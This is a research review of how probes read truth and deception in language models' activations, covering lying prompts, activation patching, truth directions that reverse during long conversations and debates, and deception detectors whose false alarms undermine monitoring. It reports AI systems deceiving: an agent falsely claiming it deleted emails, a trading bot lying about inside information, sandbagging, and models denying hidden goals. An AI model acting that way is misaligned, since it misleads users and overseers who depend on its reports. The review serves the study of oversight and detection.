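Finding out whether two prompts share a direction requires fitting a probe under one and testing it under the other. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) did this with Llama-2-70B-chat in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They used only easy statements, those that a smaller Llama labelled correctly with a probability above 0.85.

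When the larger model lied about a true statement, it tended to begin with "False", but when it lied about a false one, it often began with filler such as "That's simple!" before saying "true". Comparing only the first words would therefore have overcounted "False" answers. The researchers solved this by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the model's first word would be its answer. Accuracy then fell below 5% with the best lying prompts, compared with over 95% with the best honest ones.

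They probed the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. In the early and middle layers, many probes fitted under the honest prompt also worked under the lying prompt, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, accuracy fell as low as 10%, and the directions fitted under the two prompts became nearly opposite. The honest-prompt probes therefore match the first row of the table above in the earlier layers and the last row in the later ones.

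Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found the same progression in the residual stream of newer models, using 156 lying prompts. They took the difference between the averages for true and false statements under each prompt and calculated the cosine between the two directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it started near 1, began to fall around layer 9, passed through zero and ended near −1. (They call this rotation. It happens across layers within a single run, whereas rotation through training would change the direction at a given layer from one checkpoint to the next.)

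A frozen probe applied at the layer where the cosine crosses zero would perform at chance. This may partly explain why Ying and colleagues' probes scored only about 0.55 on statements made under a prompt to be dishonest. However, Ying and colleagues averaged over each statement's tokens and didn't test this explanation.

The reversal also occurs when the model isn't lying. Yang and colleagues described Alice and Bob facing each other across a table, with a plant on Alice's left, and asked which side the plant was on from Bob's point of view. The direction separating left from right reversed in much the same way. The simplest explanation is that late layers represent the answer the model is about to give, whatever the reason for the change.

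The rotation measure is the largest drop in cosine from an early layer to a late one, so it can be large by chance. It averaged 1.45 out of a possible 2 for lying, far more than with shuffled truth labels. It averaged 1.16 for false answers that agreed with a user's stated opinion, but shuffled labels often gave drops that large (*p* = 0.63). The evidence for a reversal is therefore much stronger for instructed lies than for false agreement with a user.

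### Finding where the lie takes effect

Activation patching can locate the parts of the network responsible for the false answer. Campbell and colleagues ran a model on the same statement with an honest prompt and with a lying prompt, copied attention heads' outputs from the honest run into the lying run, and checked whether the answer became correct.

Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23, over the last 25 tokens, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. The researchers then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 of the 320 heads in these layers made any difference on 50 test statements. Patching just those 46, fewer than 1% of the heads in the whole model, raised accuracy on scientific facts to 83%. With the same lying prompt, patching them gave only 40% accuracy on inventions, compared with 81% under the honest prompt. With another lying prompt, patching the same heads restored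 accuracy on city statements to 99%, the same as under the honest prompt.

Patching only the final token raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4% to 9%, while patching the last five raised it to 35% and the last 15 to 70%. So the lie forms over a stretch of text before the model answers. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Can LLMs Lie?* when they told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia. When they converted the intermediate activations into word predictions, "Sydney" and "Melbourne" already appeared at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. Blocking these tokens' access to the subject around layer 10, or to the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12, disrupted the lie.

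*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that three models with up to 8 billion parameters rely on some of the same attention heads when they lie on instruction and when they give false answers to agree with a user.

As in the ally-and-rival game, patching doesn't show whether the copied values carry the truth, the instruction or the planned answer, and Campbell and colleagues don't settle the question. Yang and colleagues inserted average head outputs from lying runs into honest ones. As they patched more of the most influential heads, the answers and the truth direction both moved towards those of the lying runs. They take this as a sign that the two shifts have a common cause, not as proof that turning the direction produces the lie.

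### From one word to a paragraph

These experiments make it likely that a capable model giving a brief false answer to an easy question still represents the correct one. A researcher has the best chance of reading the correct answer with a probe trained on honest contexts and applied to the middle layers, before the probe's direction starts to track the answer the model gives. But nearly all the evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters. The main exception is a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023.

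There is a more basic reason not to assume the same for assigned positions. A model told to assess a statement incorrectly has to work out whether it is true in order to obey, so finding the truth in its activations is unsurprising. A model assigned to defend New York already has its answer in the prompt and could write about snow without comparing latitudes.

One of Mallen and colleagues' datasets comes closer to this situation. The task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's rule is to look for words such as "not" or "never" in the second sentence. The name comes at the start of the prompt, so a model answering for Bob could apply the rule without working out the right answer. The best probe still recovered 98% of the gap. This suggests that models may compute the truth even when their answer doesn't require it, though training on Alice's questions had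 strongly reinforced this in these models.

A paragraph of argument also has no single answer token. In the experiments above, the model's assertion depends entirely on whether the next word is "True" or "False". Halfway through an argument, after "New York has colder", the next word is probably "winters", and it is unclear whether a late-layer truth direction would be reversed there or only where the model is about to say which city is farther north. Huan and colleagues followed longer lies token by token and found a stronger signal on the words of the lie itself. But they derived their direction by contrasting lying prompts with honest ones, so it tracks lying rather than which claims are true.

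Scoring the argument sentence by sentence with a truth probe would mostly measure whether its evidence is true. A careful debater can state only true evidence and leave the judge to infer the false conclusion. A perfect probe would then flag no sentence as false, even if the model still represented the assigned answer as wrong.

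## What changes when the model argues a side over several turns

By the third round of a debate, a model assigned to defend New York has several arguments for New York in its context, many of which it wrote itself. The short-lie experiments did not include this kind of history. A long conversation can change a truth reading more than an instruction to lie does, and sometimes reverses it.

### The factuality margin

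In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a truth direction through conversations with Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B. At each point they added a yes-or-no question, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This let them score both answers, whichever one Gemma would have given.

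Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) in a conversation about machine consciousness. The researchers fitted logistic regression on the generic questions only.

They summarise the readings with a factuality margin. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

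margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Suppose the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2 on one question, and the factual answer scores 1 and the other 2 on another. The differences are 5 and −1, so the margin is 4. A negative margin means the probe ranks the answers backwards overall. Because the margin is a sum, one large difference can hide several small reversals, and margins are only comparable between sets with the same questions. As with the paired claims about Rome and New York, the subtraction removes shifts common to both answers. This mattered in the consciousness conversation, which pushed all the scores somewhat towards "non-factual".

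### Why the researchers trained on opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted the direction on questions with no preceding conversation. They then told Gemma that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. The margin on held-out science questions fell sharply after this instruction. It became negative after they added two examples, one of them the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way, and both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

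Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8% on opposite day, so the direction may have been tracking the answer the context called for. The researchers therefore switched to mixed fitting, which adds opposite-day versions of the generic questions, labelled by what is factually true, to the fitting data. They used the resulting direction for all their main results.

### Reversals during a conversation

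The researchers tested this direction in two conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

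| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reversal appeared in almost every layer where the direction worked at all, from about layer 24 onwards. Choosing an earlier layer helps with short instructed lies, but it would not have avoided the reversal. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, did no better. The researchers kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified generic questions well without a preceding conversation, and many of these fell below chance on the same questions after a conversation.

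The readings might have reversed because the researchers were replaying a conversation Gemma had not taken part in. To check, they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it. The readings reversed in much the same way, which suggests that debate researchers can replay existing transcripts instead of generating new ones for each model.

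Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version changed little, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. These results give no reason to expect the reversals to disappear in larger models.

Steering could also have the opposite of its usual effect. The researchers fitted a different direction, at the token before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no conversation, pushing Gemma's activations along this direction made "Yes" more likely. The same push still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. Someone trying to steer a debating model towards the truth would therefore have to check the effect at the point in the debate where they planned to intervene. The test doesn't show whether Gemma uses the factuality direction, because it used a different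 direction at a different token.

### One model on both sides

The experiment closest to a debate used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. Another model wrote the script, and Gemma processed both parts. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides.

This happened even though the fitting data included opposite-day examples. Opposite day gives a model one explicit rule for answering falsely, and a direction that is robust to this rule can evidently still fail when the model takes up a position and defends it.

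The swings also show that the change is easy to undo. Lampinen and colleagues ended the chakras conversation with an extra exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back towards the factual answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions got worse, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

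Stories had much less effect. When the assistant had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly changed, and a story about a language model becoming conscious moved them only somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals reflect the role that Gemma is playing at the time, and not a deeper change in what it knows or believes. (The experiments with historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* appear to conflict with these reversals, a matter for the later discussion of persona.)

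### From machine consciousness to latitude

It is uncertain whether a model defending New York would show the same reversal. Whether language models are conscious is contested, and the question is about the model itself. The researchers label denials of consciousness as factual, but these denials may partly reflect what developers trained assistants to say. A negative margin could then mean that Gemma dropped a trained stance rather than represented a known falsehood as true. The chakras conversation is closer to a factual dispute, but it had no opponent or second side, and it ended with the model claiming to be a god.

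The number of conversations is also small, because each one needs its own set of questions. Two main conversations, one scripted argument, and two stories are too few to estimate how often readings reverse. The check with Gemma's own replies covered only the consciousness conversation, so nobody knows whether the swings would be as large if Gemma had written both sides of the argument.

All the main readings come from a "Yes" or "No" that the researchers added after the conversation, so they don't directly measure Gemma's activations while it was writing the argument. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may also change the role the model is playing.

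A debater's instructions also make the pretence unusually explicit. This makes a debate somewhat like the stories, which had little effect. But a debate also resembles the conversations that had a large effect, because the assistant speaks as the advocate instead of narrating. The experiments don't show which similarity matters more.

If a researcher pauses a debate to test the probe on basic science, a good score doesn't show that the probe still works on the topic being debated. In both of Lampinen and colleagues' main conversations, the probe would have passed this test while giving reversed readings on the topic under discussion.

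### Context that should not matter

Part of a change in a probe's reading may be unrelated to the role or the argument. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how the sentences before a claim affect probe readings. One test claim is that the shortest period of daylight in New York occurs in June. A probe that is sensitive to context should score this claim lower after the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere, because the premise counts against it.

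The probes did respond to relevant premises. In Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe fitted without any premises gave science claims an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. But premises that should have made no difference also moved the scores. The researchers measured this as

error = |*p*(after irrelevant text) − *p*(alone)| / |*p*(after relevant premise) − *p*(alone)|

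If a relevant premise raises the probe's score for a claim from 0.50 to 0.78, an error of 1 means that irrelevant text also moves the score by 0.28, up or down. The average error for this probe was 1.04 when random characters replaced the premise and 0.90 when an unrelated premise did. Fitting the probe on claims with premises reduced these errors to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still large.

A fall in the probe's reading after an argument for New York is therefore weak evidence that the argument had any effect. The researcher should also test the probe after an unrelated argument of similar length, and include some long contexts in the data used to fit the probe. Poulis and colleagues found that even a short instruction can change the truth direction, so the unrelated argument should follow the same kind of instruction.

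Two other results from Schouten and colleagues suggest how an argument could have a real effect on what a model represents as true. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the base version to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. This suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent as true whatever the context asserts, even if the model would otherwise assess it as false. In Llama 2 13B, shifting the representations of affirmed premises towards "false" along a probe's direction lowered the scores of the claims they supported by up to about ten percentage points. A debater that keeps asserting reasons for New York might raise the score of its conclusion in the same way. However, all the models in this study are small and old, and their contexts were only a few sentences long.

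### Playing a role or being persuaded

A model arguing a false position might give the false answer only because its role requires it. If so, it should return to the true answer once the role ends, even with the whole debate still in its context. If the arguments have persuaded it, it should keep giving the false answer after the role ends, as long as the arguments remain in its context.

A researcher can separate these explanations by varying the role and the arguments independently. Suppose the margin between the true and false claims is +4 in an ordinary conversation and −3 late in a debate. The two explanations predict:

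| Model has the role | Arguments in context | Margin if only the role matters | Margin if only the arguments matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | +4 | +4 |
| Yes | No | −3 | +4 |
| No | Yes | +4 | −3 |
| Yes | Yes | −3 | −3 |

In the third row, the model sees the same arguments quoted from someone else's debate. Lampinen and colleagues' main conversations correspond to the last row, where both explanations predict a reversal. Their other experiments favour role-play but don't rule out persuasion, because each speech in the two-sided script also supplied new arguments for its side, the correction at the end of the chakras conversation pointed out specific errors, and the stories differed in content from the conversations.

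Mentioning a wrong answer can change a model's answer even without an assigned role or an argument. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 119 correctly. When the user's next message stated a plausible wrong answer, without saying that the model was mistaken, 77 of those correct answers became wrong. Asking the model to answer again without naming an alternative changed only five. A debate experiment therefore needs another control, in which the prompt mentions the wrong answer but doesn't ask the model to defend it.

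### Agents that change their answer without saying so

The clearest evidence that persuasion can happen comes from models that had not been assigned a side. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, put ten copies of a model in a group chat to discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. Up to three copies were adversaries instructed to argue for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every other copy the question in a separate call that the rest of the group could not see. They tested six models on 143 questions.

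Without an adversary, 0.6% of the ordinary agents gave the false answer at the end. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversaries, the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of the turns that followed an adversary's message, but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. In a discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, one agent privately gave the false answer, "Orchies", both before and after a round in which in the chat it only asked why so many others had said Amsterdam.

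The researchers had privately asked agents to answer using both their knowledge and the discussion, so the agents might only have been summarising what the group had said. The researchers therefore replayed the transcripts and asked for the answer each agent itself believed. Of the false final answers, 86.4% remained false and 9.1% became true. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference, so the agents were not just trying to stay consistent with themselves.

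Huang and colleagues reported private answers but did not record activations, so we can't tell whether a probe would still have separated Amsterdam from Orchies while an agent privately answered "Orchies". They also did not report private answers for the adversaries, who were the ones arguing an assigned position. The study shows that listeners can change their minds without saying so, but it does not show that advocates persuade themselves.

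One result does hint that asserting a false claim can lead an agent to hold it privately. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that held the true answer and spoke first in a round, before any other agent could influence them. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% privately held it after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Agents that were already wavering may have been more likely both to endorse the claim and to hold it afterward, so this doesn't show that endorsing it caused the change. Assigned debates could test this better, because researchers can randomly choose which agents must assert the false claim.

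In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two models took opposite sides on a moral dilemma or a question about safety and tried to convince each other for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5's stated view had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Each model had both defended a side and read its opponent's case, so these figures combine the effects of the two. The topics were ones on which models often disagree, and the researchers measured only answers and choices of action.

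### Where to read during an argument

The earliest useful reading comes after the model receives its assignment but before it writes anything. There are no arguments yet that could have changed the reading, so any difference from the ordinary reading must come from the prompt. However, the last token of the prompt also reflects what the model is about to write, which makes it easy to confuse the truth with the assigned side.

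Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, took readings at this point. They told models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. Adding the passage changed the direction of this difference more when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse the difference vectors both with and without the passage, leaving the angle between them unchanged. The angle therefore measures how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, whichever is correct. To measure how the model represents truth before it writes its first word, a researcher can add the two competing claims in fixed wording, as at the end of a debate, and compare their scores to get a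 baseline for later readings.

Reading a model's activations at each claim as it writes adds nothing to the text. It can show where in the argument a signal changes, and whether the activations mark a specific sentence as false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, show that such readings can work in long answers. They used another model with web search to label names, dates and citations as supported or not, and trained probes to score each token. Each name or date got the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Probes trained on short answers did not reach this level on long ones, so a debate probe will probably need labelled examples from long arguments too. However, these probes were trained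 to detect invented details, not claims a model had been told to defend.

After the turn, the researcher can add the competing claims to a copy of the transcript, which leaves the debate undisturbed and gives the most direct comparison with the reading taken before the first word. The claims are worth adding both in the advocate's voice and in a new exchange that ends the role, because a reading that recovers in the new exchange suggests role-play.

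Readings taken after the turn can't establish what the model was representing while it argued. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a model that says it has secretly picked a number and later reveals a 7. If every step before the reveal is deterministic, the model is in the same state in every run until then. Random sampling can still make it reveal different numbers, so the 7 need not have existed earlier. Adding a claim about Rome likewise puts the model in a new state, and it may work out the answer only then.

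Repetition can also distort later probe scores. Tran fitted a probe on whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, froze it and asked the model to answer again. When the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even on questions not used to fit the probe. The rise was smaller in Llama-3-8B, and the effect did not replicate in four other models. If a debater model shows this effect, repeating "New York" could raise that claim's score without changing how the model represents latitude. Subtracting one claim's score from the other's would not remove the distortion, because repetition raises only one of them.

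A researcher who wants to add readings later can run the saved transcript through the model again, but should first check that this reproduces the original activations. Tran's recomputed activations for first answers failed this check, as their cosine similarity to the stored ones was only 0.81.

A reading taken in a neutral context, with no role or debate, shows what the model represents when someone simply asks about Rome and New York. Repeating the reading after a debate adds nothing if the weights are the same, because the new conversation contains no trace of the old one. Repeating it is informative after the model has been trained on debates, because any change must then come from the new weights.

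## What detectors of deceptive intent can and cannot add

Truth probes can miss an argument that misleads with true statements, such as those about New York's snow. Deception probes, which are classifiers trained to separate a model's activations under honest and dishonest instructions or behaviour, look better suited to this case. In principle, one could flag a misleading argument in which every sentence is true. Whether they do depends on what they learned to detect from their training examples.

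### The same sentence under opposite instructions

The most widely copied design comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researcher inserts a simple factual sentence, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, as the model's reply in two conversations. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one conversation, and a dishonest person in the other. The researcher then trains a logistic regression to predict, from the activations at each token, which prompt the model received.

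The researcher leaves out the last five tokens of each sentence, so the activations stop at around "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest". The probe therefore can't learn from whether the finished sentence is true. To score a new reply, the researcher averages the probe's scores over the reply's tokens.

Every sentence appears once with each label, so its truth can't help predict the label. A perfect truth probe would give both copies the same score and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this task.

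The training examples differ only in the prompt and anything the prompt causes. The probe might detect an intention to deceive, the instruction itself, or a false ending the model is preparing (a model told to be dishonest may be about to write "smallest"). The training data can't distinguish these possibilities.

### High scores and alarms on honest replies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on instructed deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that they tested it on spontaneous deception. Smith and colleagues describe one of the tests, an insider-trading scenario in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Another test involved sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of one's capabilities.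 Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 in these settings.

The probe transferred far beyond the sentences about whales it was trained on, but it also sometimes fired on completely honest replies. In follow-up work, Avi Parrack and colleagues confirmed that such probes respond to spurious cues and often flag harmless fiction and role-play. An earlier test found that similar classifiers mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

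The high scores also depend on the model. Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of prompts with Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the Llama 3.3 70B that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, and got an AUROC of only 0.518 on sandbagging.

### How much depends on the prompt pair

To find out what makes these probes succeed or fail, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of them on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of prompts, the factual sentences, the tokens and the layer, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained:

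share = variation between the choices' averages / total variation

For example, if two probes built from one prompt pair score 0.80 and 0.84, and two built from another score 0.60 and 0.64, the choice of pair explains 96% of the variation.

In the experiment, the prompt pair explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the factual sentences 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. When the researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. The layer's share is small partly because they tested only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42. The choice of tokens explained little even though one option read only the chat's formatting tokens, so the factual sentence may contribute little to what these probes learn.

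Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. The probes depend heavily on the prompts, which fits that conclusion but would also be true if they only recognised different kinds of instruction.

Their tests on ten datasets show that the performance of one prompt pair can vary widely. Goldowsky-Dill's original pair had an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game, in which the model has to persuade the user of something false. It scored 0.374 on the "known facts" part of MASK, the benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with its neutral answers. An AUROC below 0.5 means the pair tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

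In one example that suggests why, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe built from a pair of prompts about stating or contradicting the facts classified this example correctly.

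They built 16 such pairs, each for a different type of deception, and found a better one than the original for every dataset:

| Dataset | Original pair | Best matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

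The right-hand column overstates performance because the researchers picked the best pair after seeing its results on the same data. The best single pair, chosen on separate examples, averaged only 0.721. But the gains aren't just luck, since a pair chosen on half of a dataset came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also generated new examples of each type of deception, and the pair designed for that type beat the original in 12 of 16 cases.

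*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) shows the same sensitivity in two Chinese models that conceal facts about politically sensitive topics. The researchers tried ten prompt pairs and chose a different one for each model. Someone studying debate would therefore need labelled debates to choose a pair for that setting.

### When a detector meets a new kind of lie

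Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lies told by open-weight models. They sorted the lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie was about. Detectors that worked on one kind often failed on another, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried to fix this with different layers, more complex probes and more varied training lies. They tested Mistral Small 3.1 on four parts of the benchmark. In the table, the transferred probe is a logistic regression trained on other lies, using activations at one-fifth and two-thirds of the model's depth. The fresh probe was trained on half of the test dataset, using activations at a follow-up question, also at two-thirds depth.

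| The lie | Transferred, early layer | Transferred, later layer | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to prevent harm | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, all six transferred methods scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at the later layer. Kretschmar and colleagues also found an AUROC of 0.12 there for one probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes consistently score an honest admission as more deceptive than a false denial. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make the denial its expected reply, much as the Boeing spokesperson's role called for a lie.

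The fresh probes show that activations differ between honest and dishonest replies, although a probe fitted within one dataset can exploit any difference in that dataset. More complex probes helped only in some cases. Training data that combined fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result, but the researchers used only 1,000 examples of it.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from probes trained on a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. In one test, two models trained by researchers both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The most flexible probe, a small neural network that combines information across layers and tokens, separated the lies from the honest denials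 with an AUROC of 0.995. This is a substantial advance on the work of Cooney and colleagues, who had found probes ineffective at detecting lies about hidden goals.

Hollinsworth and colleagues have a narrower target, however. They look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model itself believes to be false, rather than deceptive intent, and they explicitly exclude misleading but true statements. Their probe is therefore closer to a truth probe than to the original instruction-pair probe, and it isn't meant to catch a debater who writes only about snow.

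### How an AUROC of 0.979 can miss most lies

Even a detector with an excellent AUROC may be of little use if false alarms have serious consequences. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up a mailbox, while messages, faulty tools or quotas put them under pressure. A language model then compared each agent's report with a record of the agent's actions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

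For false claims of this kind, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 non-deceptive runs by Gemini models. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 7 of the 37 deceptive runs, compared with 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

These figures are compatible because AUROC covers every threshold, while the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends only on the few highest-scoring honest replies. Suppose a detector scores 100 honest replies and 10 lies, and two of the honest replies score higher than all the lies. Each lie outscores the other 98 honest replies, so the AUROC is 0.98. But a 1% limit allows only one false alarm, so the threshold has to be above the second-highest honest reply, and the detector catches none of the lies.

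AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. Connecting the probe's three reported points and the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an area of about 0.978. Nearly all of this area (0.95) comes from false-alarm rates above 5%, which an overseer might never accept.

That calculation assumes all the rates use the same units, but Zhang and colleagues count detections per run and false alarms per neutral turn. Runs averaged 16 turns. If every run had 16, a 1% false alarm rate per turn could affect as few as 1% of honest runs, if the alarms all fell in the same few runs, or as many as 16%, if each fell in a different run. The detection rate is also uncertain, because 7 detections in 37 deceptive runs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 10% to 34%.

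The probe's labels and activations give further reasons not to read this as detection of intent. Zhang and colleagues label a report deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the agent meant. They also took the activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the Gemini transcripts, not from Gemini itself. The probe can therefore use what a reader might infer from the transcript, but not anything that only Gemini represented internally. The same method applied to a debate would measure how another model represents the argument.

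### Holding the assignment fixed

If a deception probe gives a model a higher score when it defends New York than when it answers a neutral question, the reason may be that the model takes the claim to be false, or just that it is playing an advocate. As with truth probes, the right comparison is with the same model defending Rome.

The table gives the scores that three idealised probes would produce, with 1 for an alarm:

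| What the probe detects | Neutral answer, "Rome" | Defends Rome as assigned | Defends New York as assigned | Assigned New York but concedes Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to persuade | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A claim the model takes to be false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A departure from the assigned role | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can distinguish the first two probes by comparing the two assigned defences, but not by comparing the neutral answer with the defence of New York. In the two assigned defences, both debaters follow the same instruction and only the truth of the assigned answer differs.

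von Klinski and colleagues show how much a change of prompt can flatter a detector. They rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on their characters with false beliefs. When the true answers came after an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones after a character prompt, its AUROC for separating them was 0.862. With both answers after the same character prompt, it fell to 0.438. On the brackets test, where the right answer breaks the formatting rule, the probe scored 0.170, so it too favoured the obedient wrong answer.

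Even when the prompt is the same, truth-telling is confounded with disobedience if the true reply breaks the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues also tested a probe trained on pairs of true and false replies to identical prompts. On the characters, it scored about the same with separate prompts (0.906) as with a shared one (0.901), but it scored only 0.032 on the brackets test. Comparing the last two columns of the table has the same problem, because the debater that tells the truth also disobeys. Comparing the two assigned defences avoids it, since both debaters obey.

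In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to this design. They took multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and business ethics, reduced each to one right and one wrong option, and had models argue for each. They used the same prompt for both, changing only the assigned option. They told the model that it could put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy and that it should not mention the other option. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the end of the argument.

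Probes performed near chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They reached 70% to 80% accuracy on ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters and about 90% on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. Accuracy peaked around two-thirds of the way through the network.

The instruction stayed the same, so the probes had to detect whether the assigned answer was correct, though Boxo and colleagues call this detecting deception. The result is encouraging for truth probes on arguments, but it is less clear that the probes detected what the model itself believed. The labels came from an answer key, so the model may have believed some of the wrong answers it defended. The arguments for wrong answers may also have been weaker. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the arguments from their text and describe the probes as competitive with it, which suggests that the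 wording revealed a good deal about whether the answer was correct.

### Whether an assigned argument is deception

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. A debater assigned the false position that New York is farther north seems to fit this definition, because it tries to convince the judge of that position and wins if it succeeds.

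Actors and novelists knowingly say false things without deceiving anyone, because the audience knows it is fiction. A judge who knows that a researcher assigned the sides has had a similar warning. The grading guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, follows this reasoning. Under the guide, arguing for a position doesn't count as deceptive unless the model also fabricates support or frames things in a deliberately misleading way.

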